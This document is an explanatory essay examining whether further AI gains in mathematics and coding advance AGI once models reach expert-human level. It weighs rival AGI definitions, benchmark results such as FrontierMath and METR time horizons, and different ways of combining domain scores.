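# Whether progress in mathematics and coding still matters for AGI once models reach expert-human level

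## The question and the argument in four premises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that matches humans across the breadth of cognitive abilities, whereas a chess engine or a spam filter handles a single task. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 article on military technology. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), and Ben Goertzel used it as a book title. Several of the largest AI companies now name AGI as their goal, and mathematics and programming are among the fields where their models have advanced most. One argument is that models which already match human experts in these two fields gain very little generality from getting better still, so new successes there bring them little closer to AGI.

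GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows why people disagree. Astra writes mathematical proofs that a computer can verify, according to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions with a million-dollar prize on each, and then several hundred other open problems. Yet Astra did badly when the research group Scale Labs and the start-up Elorian asked it questions about pictures and video clips that people can answer at a glance, such as whether a car will fit through the gap between two parked ones. People answered 93.1% of the 522 questions correctly and Astra 53.6%, the best result of 25 models, according to the Russian press report *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense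 показал* (2026).

Chatbots also fail at simple everyday questions. The Indian Express reports that a software engineer in Sri Lanka told several chatbots he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, and they told him to walk. Such anecdotes go out of date quickly, and current models are not helpless outside mathematics. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was consistently right 92.4% of the time on a Google DeepMind test of elementary skills such as counting blocks and reading signs. That score is high, but it is odd that a system that also works at the frontier of mathematics does not always get such easy questions right.

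### Rival definitions of AGI

How much the contrast matters depends on what AGI means, and there are at least four answers in use.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold for AGI at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results, and divides general intelligence into ten equally weighted components. These include mathematical ability, visual processing, working memory and the storage of new long-term memories, but coding is not a separate component.

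In *Position* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, prefer defining levels of AGI to setting a single threshold. They rate a system on performance, which is how it compares with adults who have the relevant skill, and on generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. "Competent AGI" requires at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks and "Expert AGI" the 90th, but they leave open which tasks count and what share of them a system must pass. Burnell and colleagues, a later DeepMind team, partly address this by identifying ten faculties, from perception to social cognition, and propose comparing each system with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education.

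OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Under this definition, a mental ability counts only to the extent that some paid job needs it. The company has since treated the term more loosely. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a new statement of principles with less emphasis on AGI. At the Astra launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". When one asked if this was a formal declaration, he called AGI more of a spiritual concept, according to 虎嗅网.

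*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) instead measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given the knowledge it starts with and the practice it gets. On this view, high skill is weak evidence of intelligence, since a developer with unlimited training data can bring a system to any level of skill. Chollet also argues that general intelligence is a matter of degree and always relative to some range of tasks.

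The same system can therefore meet one definition of AGI and fail another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the example of a system that beats the educated adult on knowledge-heavy tasks but scores near the bottom on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI, the benchmark series that grew out of Chollet's paper. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. As Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas an early language model was general but barely articulate. If Agüera y Arcas's definition is right, there is no need to ask whether proving another theorem brings AGI nearer. But Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, is surely closer to common usage when he reserves the term for AI that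 is more capable than skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, and under any such definition the question remains open.

### Domains, benchmarks and jagged profiles

A domain is a broad area of ability, such as mathematics, coding, vision or long-term memory, that is used in many different tasks. A benchmark is a sample of tasks from a domain. Testers give a system a fixed set of inputs with known correct outputs and score its responses.

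Around 2021, OpenAI gave a set of grade-school word problems to an early model and to children between nine and twelve. The children scored 60% and the model 55%, and Mint reports that the researchers jumped up and down. By 2023, the company's best model solved the same problems easily. Such a test is saturated, meaning that the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Researchers can't tell from a saturated benchmark whether the ability it tests has stopped growing or is growing as fast as ever, so they write a harder one.

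Expert-human level means performing as well as people who work professionally in the domain, on a stated set of tasks and under stated conditions. Todd's reason for choosing professionals is that employers do not hire people at random, so beating a random person is not very interesting. The standard is demanding, and for some purposes it exceeds what AGI requires. For example, the mathematics in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI runs from arithmetic to calculus, while most professional mathematicians work on more advanced material.

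A jagged profile combines very high scores in some domains with very low scores in others, compared with a typical human. The word comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, who described "jagged intelligence" on social media in 2024. "Some things work extremely well (by human standards) while some things fail catastrophically", he wrote, and it is hard to know in advance which things will work and which will fail. He contrasted this with people, whose abilities tend to be correlated and to improve together from birth to adulthood. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, explains the term as a picture of an uneven boundary between what AI can and cannot do.

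As the boundary moves, the kinds of failure change. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November 2026 review of an Anthropic model, finds that the remaining gaps have less to do with simple errors than with taste and judgment. When the reviewer, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked for a website that would make a notoriously hard poetry course fun, the first version was accurate but joyless. The model fixed it within minutes after he complained, but it had not noticed the problem on its own. TheZvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* is harsher about GPT-6.2 Astra, saying that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Each piece reports one user's impressions, without a controlled comparison.

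Mathematics and coding have pulled ahead partly because of how developers train models. A language model first learns to predict text from a vast amount of writing. Developers then give it thousands of problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result, a formal proof, or code that must pass a series of tests. The model attempts each problem many times, and the program marks each attempt right or wrong. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the kinds of steps that led to right answers more probable and the others less so, and the process repeats. This is called reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. Because no person has to grade the work, developers can run it on a vast scale. The method is much harder to apply when nobody can write a checker, for example to judge whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone. It also strengthens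 whatever the checker rewards, which is not always what the user wanted.

### Three ways a domain can matter

People who argue about whether mathematics "matters" for AGI often mean different things by the word.

They may mean that mathematics is a part of AGI. A system that matches humans in every area must be able to do mathematics, so progress in mathematics is progress toward AGI, at least until the system is good enough. After that point, further progress counts only if the definition of AGI includes ability beyond the level required.

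Or they may treat a high score in mathematics as a sign of ability elsewhere. With people this is a reasonable inference, for the reason Karpathy gave, and researchers have come to make it about machines too. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) names five benchmarks commonly used as evidence for or against general intelligence in language models, and three of them (GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval) test mathematics or coding. Chollet objects that the inference depends on how the skill was acquired. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it through a general ability to learn, and their skill is good evidence of that ability. A chess program acquires its skill differently, and its designers may have supplied all the general intelligence the project needed.

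Finally, mathematics and coding may be a means of producing AGI. AI systems are software, and building them takes a lot of code and a fair amount of mathematics, so a model that is superb at both might help its makers build a successor with the abilities it lacks. Todd calls the automation of coding "an important waypoint to automating AI R&D". Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Recursive AI", for a system that can run the entire cycle of AI research without people, and under their definitions it may arrive before or after AGI. A model with almost no visual ability could help greatly in building AGI even if its own abilities stayed as uneven as before.

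### The four premises

The argument that further gains add little can now be put in order.

1. Models are at expert-human level in mathematics and coding.
2. AGI needs adequate ability in every domain, and surplus in one domain does not offset a deficit in another.
3. Other domains lag behind the level that AGI needs.
4. Gains in mathematics and coding do not raise the other domains.

Therefore, further gains in mathematics and coding add little to progress toward AGI.

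Let *a* be a system's ability in a domain and *m* the minimum that AGI requires there. The shortfall in that domain is *m* − *a* if the ability is below the minimum, and zero otherwise. The distance to AGI is the sum of the shortfalls over all domains. If expert level is at least the minimum, premise 1 implies that the shortfall in mathematics and coding is zero. Premise 2 rules out negative shortfalls, so further progress in these domains cannot take it below zero. By premise 3, other domains still have shortfalls, and by premise 4, progress in mathematics and coding does not reduce them. Strictly, the four premises imply that such progress does nothing to reduce the distance to AGI. The word "little" in the conclusion allows for premises that are only roughly true.

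Of the four premises, the second is stated most plainly in the literature. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, however well the other parts run. Burnell and colleagues say, more cautiously, that a system with a significant weakness in even one of their ten faculties will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most humans can do.

Each premise has its critics. Some dispute the first premise, that models are at expert level, because they think tests overstate the models' ability. Professional work includes much that no benchmark measures. The Indian Express notes, for example, that coding systems write code very fast but are weaker at seeing how each piece fits into a larger application. If these critics are right, models still fall short in mathematics and coding, and further gains there would contribute directly to AGI.

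There are two objections to premise 2's rule that strengths cannot offset weaknesses. First, the definitions from OpenAI and from Morris and colleagues require only "most" work or "most" tasks, so a system can meet either definition while remaining very bad at something. Second, engineers already use a model's strengths to make up for its weaknesses, for instance by feeding it very long documents at every session because it cannot store new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues call such devices "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of generality, but an engineer whose system works may not care.

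Two replies also apply to premise 3, that other domains lag. The first is that the gaps are closing. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, reports results from a test of telling the time from pictures of clock faces. A group of five people scored 89.1%, while the leading model scored 13.3% in 2025 and 66.7% a year later. The second reply is that breadth is hard to measure. Burnell and colleagues find large holes in the available tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's grasp of its own thinking). Without good tests for a domain, no one can establish whether it lags or leads.

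Premise 4, that gains in mathematics and coding leave other domains where they were, faces two objections. The objection from transfer is that training in one domain can improve performance in another. A model that has practised long chains of careful reasoning on proofs might reason better about contracts or medical cases. The objection from means is that a model may use its skills to build a better successor. Even if training on mathematics doesn't improve a model's ability to interpret images, the model may write the code for a successor that interprets them well. An advocate of the argument has to answer both objections, because premise 4 is false if gains in mathematics and coding raise the lagging domains by either route.

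## Whether models have reached expert level in mathematics and coding

Premise 1 covers many kinds of work. Mathematicians may solve problems with known answers, prove open conjectures, or decide which questions deserve attention and build the theory needed to answer them. Programmers may fix a well-described bug in an afternoon or maintain a large system for years. Models are much better at some of these tasks than at others, so the premise can be true of only some of them.

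### Problems with known answers

*FrontierMath Tier 4* is a set of 50 research-level problems, written by professional mathematicians, that can take experts weeks to solve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, launched it in July 2025. A model can run Python programs while it works. An automated checker then compares its final answer, such as a number, with the correct one, without grading the reasoning.

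When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched, the best model solved about 5% of its problems. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31%. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and it later solved the last problem that no model had solved. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

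The first and last of these scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 the testers corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7 more, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Faulty problems may have caused some of the early failures. But even if the best model of July 2025 had deserved credit for all 19 of them, its score would have risen only to about 43%, so most of the improvement is real.

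OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, so it is reasonable to suspect that its models benefit from access to the problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* discloses that OpenAI has the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems then used in testing, but not for the other 20. If this access had helped OpenAI's models, they should have done better on the 28. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the other 20, though with so few problems the difference could be chance. A model that solves nearly all 48 must also solve nearly all of the 20 that OpenAI doesn't have.

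No mathematician works in all the fields that such a test covers, so Astra's range here probably exceeds any individual's. But whoever wrote each problem had already done part of the work by finding a question with a definite answer that existing methods can reach. Because only the final answer counts, a model can also sometimes succeed with a good guess that it could not prove.

### Open conjectures

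Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a test that removes both advantages. The mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues the many hundreds of mathematical problems that Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed. Of the 652 still open in August 2026, Bloom picked 68 that he considered difficult and important. A human solution to any of them had to merit at least a paper in a high-level journal. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

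Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Four of the first five models solved no problems. Astra solved two, one with a counterexample after 15 hours and the other with a proof after 16.

The 3% score compares with a human score of zero, because Bloom chose only problems that nobody had solved. A single success on this test is therefore strong evidence that a model has reached expert level, while a failure is almost no evidence either way. Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

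The Lean requirement also makes the test harder than ordinary research. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, with an 18-page written proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to prove from scratch a deep theorem that the written proof could cite. A model could find a correct argument, but the budget could run out while it was formalising it.

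### How the comparison changes the verdict

The Erdős test shows how much "expert level" depends on what counts as success. Astra's official score excludes extra attempts made with larger budgets and varied software. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists the problems that humans or machines have solved since August.

| What counts as success | Solved, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| Astra, in a single attempt costing up to $300 | 2 (3%) |
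| Astra, in every one of several attempts | 2 (3%) |
| Astra, in at least one attempt | 5 (7%) |
| Anyone, by 29 October 2026 | 17 (25%) |

The result also depends on which humans Astra is compared with. A typical professional mathematician would very probably solve none of these problems in 72 hours, so Astra beats that standard on every row. It also beats the best specialists on the few problems it solved, because they had tried those problems and failed. But this second comparison is lopsided, since the specialists would win on a set of conjectures that they had proved last year and models could not.

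The comparison also depends on how much time each side gets. Astra's two official solutions took 15 and 16 hours, so in a one-hour contest both sides would probably have scored zero. A month would help a human specialist, and more computing helped Astra, but it was expensive. The official run cost roughly $20,000, while reaching five solutions cost over $220,000 across all attempts. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. Most of the money went on failures, including 172 attempts at problems that Astra never solved.

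Epoch AI found that GPT-5 could solve every problem in a group of hard school contest problems, but not every time. It scored over two thirds, and solved each problem at least once in four tries. On the Erdős set, Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but made no progress on most of the rest. More attempts would make up for GPT-5's inconsistency on the contest problems, but perhaps not for Astra's failures on the Erdős set. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives an earlier example of extra attempts adding little. On the easier FrontierMath tiers, 32 runs of GPT-5 produced only one solution that no other run had already found.

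### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI released solutions to many of the 17 solved Erdős problems on 6 October 2026. That day it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, claiming progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that a result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger thezvi (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. That implies some progress on roughly 9% of them.

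The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. It holds that all the zeros that matter lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a region that narrows with height. The manuscript claims to exclude them from a strip of constant width. This would not prove the hypothesis, but Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that for a human it would be "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

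Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of OpenAI's main results had Lean proofs. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean proofs, as thezvi notes. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, some perhaps serious, among those without machine checks.

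Human readers have made slow progress with the papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The colleague said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, though Hector Pasten in Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than before.

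A Lean proof establishes only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean code did not correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, but by a different argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

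On 26 October OpenAI announced further results, which vary just as much in how far anyone can check them. One is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long any program must take to solve certain logical puzzles. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper, but one strong enough to refute the hypothesis. Two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis are helping to organise an independent review. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that Anthropic also claims a disproof. OpenAI also says that its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework behind modern physics, has sound foundations. OpenAI has left it to a committee of five physicists to decide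 when to release the 1,147-page proof, so outsiders have no reason to count that result yet.

If each of the 372 problems counts as one main result, a cautious reader who accepts only results with a Lean proof would be left with about 150. Even if a few of those prove something slightly different from what the paper claims, no human mathematician has done comparable work in a month. So the best model is already beyond expert level at proving conjectures on some problems.

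### Choosing questions and building theory

Mathematicians also invent concepts that others use. Newton and Leibniz, for instance, are famous for developing calculus, which let people ask and answer thousands of new questions. None of the tests above measures this kind of work.

In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt argued, in an interview collected in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, that AI's mathematical abilities could remain jagged for a long time. He said this before Astra and the October manuscripts existed. Models took on major open problems within the year, but his claim about unevenness has held up well. Astra solves one Erdős problem every time and fails completely on others that Bloom put in the same class. The unreleased model can make a breakthrough on the zeta function and yet write papers that specialists can't follow.

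Originality is harder to judge. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from an early version of Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that people prepared the manuscripts with the model. Experts later told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The proofs still have value, and human mathematicians also build on recent papers, but a solved problem is weaker evidence of new ideas than it first seems.

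It is unclear who chose the questions in October. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of them, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed, and suspected that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this, according to Infobae. If the mathematicians are right, models can already generate research questions. But producing thousands of questions and answering some of them is different from picking the few that would change a field. Publishing the failures, as Sutherland asked OpenAI to do, would help outsiders tell which of these the model had done.

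Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, nevertheless said that AI went from the standard of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher during 2026, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. More mathematicians now report using AI, though most of them still use it as an assistant. In August, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, but Epoch AI found that only 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

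### Coding

The evidence on coding is less dramatic, partly because coding has no equivalent of a famous open conjecture. For years the standard test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from public software projects. A model receives the project's code and the report or request, edits the code, and passes if the edited code passes a set of automatic tests.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured coding ability well. Its staff had examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. They also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Bad tests lower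 a model's score, while prior exposure raises it, so neither a high score nor one below 100% is good evidence of whether a model has reached expert level.

Combining many benchmarks reduces the influence of any one faulty test. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which places models on a common scale, and also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Anthropic's models, by contrast, have been better at software than at mathematics for most of their history. Models therefore don't advance at the same rate in the two fields that premise 1 groups together. The index also compares models only with each other, so it doesn't show where a human expert would rank.

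METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares models directly with people. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. METR later estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

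METR warns that its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, and estimating it requires many tasks near that length, with both failures and successes. METR has few tasks that long, so once a model solves most of them, the estimate depends on a handful of results, and the true horizon could be much longer.

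Half the time is also a low standard for a professional. Write *h* for the 50% horizon and *t* for the length of a task. METR's curve then has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizon was roughly a fifth of the 50% one, which corresponds to a *b* of about 0.86. If the same ratio still holds, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds four times out of five on tasks of about three hours. To succeed 99 times out of 100 it would need tasks of under five minutes. The curve is least trustworthy at that end, because a few broken tasks are enough to spoil a near-perfect record, but it does show how fast the impressive figure shrinks when someone needs dependable work.

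The figure also depends on which expert the model is compared with. In the same paper, METR had outside contractors fix issues in its own code, and they took several times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that takes a capable newcomer sixteen hours may take someone who knows the system only a morning. METR's times come mostly from people without that familiarity, so a model that matches them on a task has matched a competent professional who is new to the system, rather than one who knows it well.

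### The version of premise 1 that holds

Premise 1 is well supported if it means that the best models match or beat a typical professional mathematician or programmer on self-contained problems whose solutions a program can check. In mathematics, they have also solved some problems that every specialist who tried had failed to solve. In coding, the evidence is strongest for tasks of up to a few hours and weaker for long projects that require keeping a whole system working. Nobody has shown that premise 1 is true in the broader sense that models can do everything professional mathematicians and programmers do.

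Whether this narrower version is enough for the argument depends on the minimum that AGI requires, *m* in the earlier formula. The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues requires mathematics only up to calculus, and models passed that point some time ago. If AGI must instead do a professional's whole job, models still fall short in both fields on reliability over long projects, on explaining results so that others can use them, and on judging which problems are worth solving. Gains in those abilities within mathematics and coding would be direct progress towards AGI, but proving another conjecture by the same methods would not.

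## What further gains add under different definitions and scoring rules

Premise 2 claims that ability above the minimum in a domain earns no extra credit, and that strength in one domain cannot offset weakness in another. Whether these claims hold depends on how a definition combines many abilities into a single verdict. The ten-domain definition from Hendrycks and colleagues is the easiest to examine because it uses numerical scores.

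### Ten domains with a ceiling on each

Hendrycks and colleagues give each of ten domains 10 points, and a system that earns all 100 counts as AGI. They split each domain's points among narrower abilities. Mathematics, for example, has 2 points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. Graders check whether the system can do tasks of each kind, and a system that far exceeds what the tasks require gets full marks but no extra points. A perfect total represents the abilities of a highly proficient educated adult, a level most people with a degree would not reach. The definition does not require the combined knowledge of all such adults, which it explicitly rejects as a superhuman standard.

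| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Points GPT-5 lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
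| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **43** |

On-the-spot reasoning means solving unfamiliar problems without a learned method. Storage is the ability to keep new information from experience, and retrieval is the ability to recall stored information fluently and without making things up.

Mathematics accounts for 6 of the 30 points by which GPT-5 outscores GPT-4, and only on-the-spot reasoning accounts for more. Progress in mathematics therefore still mattered for AGI in 2023, when GPT-4 had no points for geometry or calculus. But GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics, so later models can't gain any more points there. Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4 and the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 add nothing to the AGI score. By contrast, raising memory storage from 0 to 30 out of 100 would add 3 points, even though a person with a memory that poor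 would struggle to live alone.

Coding is neither a domain nor one of the narrower abilities, so a system that had never learned to program could in principle score 100%. Progress in coding can raise the total only if another ability improves with it, such as planning, which is worth 1 point.

The total is the earlier distance formula in another form. If the minimum in each domain is full marks, GPT-5's shortfalls add up to 43. The ceiling ensures that surplus earns no credit, which is the first claim in premise 2. The second claim holds only at a total of 100%, which requires full marks in every domain. Below that, strengths in some domains can offset weaknesses in others. A successor to GPT-5 could rise from 57% to 67% by gaining perfect memory storage, or by gaining the missing points in reasoning and speed while still storing no memories. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system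 with a total of 90% and no memory storage would suffer from a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) apply the ceiling to forecasting. They advise anyone judging how near AGI is to "focus on where models still fall short, not excel". Their analysis leaves out mathematics, reading, writing and general knowledge because models already match most educated people in those areas. Khoja also helped write the definition.

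The rule shows where points are missing but not which improvement would recover them. Khoja and Hiscott suspect that GPT-5's remaining trouble with reasoning puzzles comes mostly from poor visual perception. If so, better vision could recover up to 11 points: 6 in visual processing, 3 in visual working memory and 2 in reasoning. That is slightly more than perfect memory would add, although memory storage is the domain with the largest gap.

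These profiles are also old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relied on the published figures. The table is good evidence of how the scoring rule works, but it does not show how the best current models score.

### How far a strength can offset a weakness

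*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) separates two questions that a simple average combines. The first is whether the scores share a scale. Marking law and mathematics from zero to one doesn't make a 0.05 gain in law the same amount of improvement as a 0.05 gain in mathematics. The second is how much a scoring rule should let strength in one domain make up for weakness in another, which is called compensability. Reynolds thinks the answer depends on how the score is used. A rough index of overall ability can allow trade-offs, but a law firm using an AI research assistant can't accept a citation to a case that nobody can find, however good the rest of the memo is.

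Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, makes compensability a number that an evaluator can vary. Let *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ be a system's scores in *n* domains, each from 0 to 100. The total *T* is their generalized mean:

*T* = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When the exponent *p* is 1, the total is the arithmetic mean, which Hendrycks and colleagues use. Lower values of *p* give low scores more influence. As *p* approaches 0, the total approaches the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls toward minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. A system that scores 100 in one domain and 25 in another gets 62.5 under the arithmetic mean, 50 under the geometric mean, 40 under the harmonic mean and 25 under the minimum.

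The formula also gives the value of a small gain in a single domain, *j*. Write *S* for the average of the scores after raising each to the power *p*, so that *T* = *S*^(1/*p*). Each extra point in domain *j* changes *S* by (*p*/*n*) × *s*ⱼ^(*p*−1). Each unit of change in *S* changes *T* by (1/*p*) × *T*^(1−*p*). Multiplying the two gives

gain in *T* per point in domain *j* = (1/*n*) × (*T*/*s*ⱼ)^(1−*p*).

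At *p* = 1 the second factor equals 1, so a point is worth the same in every domain. At any lower *p*, a point is worth more than average in domains where the system scores below its total, and less than average where it scores above.

Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 whose memory storage has risen to 30 while everything else has stayed the same. The formula gives these values for that profile:

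| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 60 | 54 | 49 | 30 |
| Value of one more point in mathematics | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Value of one more point in storage | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0 |

The mathematics row assumes that the scale continues past 100, since with a ceiling there every entry would be zero. Gains in mathematics past 100 still raise the geometric and harmonic means, though much less than gains in memory do. The less a scoring rule lets strengths make up for weaknesses, the less gains past 100 add, but only a ceiling or the strict minimum reduces their value to zero.

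The minimum is too insensitive to be much use as a measure of progress. In the last column, an extra point in storage adds nothing because speed is also at 30, and the total cannot rise until both improve. Fourati similarly rejects the minimum because it ignores every improvement outside the weakest domain.

To avoid choosing a single exponent, Fourati averages the total over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5, based on an earlier arithmetic total of 58% for GPT-5. GPT-5 scores more than three times as high as GPT-4 but is still much further from AGI than the 58% suggests.

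Fourati argues that these lower figures are more realistic because they resemble results on hard reasoning tests. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on a collection of difficult language problems. This is weak support, because it uses a different test for each model. The figures also don't match in the paper's other example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which gets 67% across 17 benchmarks by the same method but scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2.

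### The trouble with a score of zero

GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, which causes a problem for every exponent of zero or below. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, and a harmonic mean requires dividing by zero. Fourati therefore replaces any score below a tiny positive floor with that floor.

The floor, or minimum score an evaluator allows in any domain, largely determines the geometric mean. For GPT-5's published profile, the mean is about 39 with a floor of 1 point and about 15 with a floor of 0.0001 points. Each tenfold cut in the floor lowers the total by about a fifth. No memory test could distinguish a system with a hundredth of an adult's ability from one with a millionth, so no evidence could establish which floor is right.

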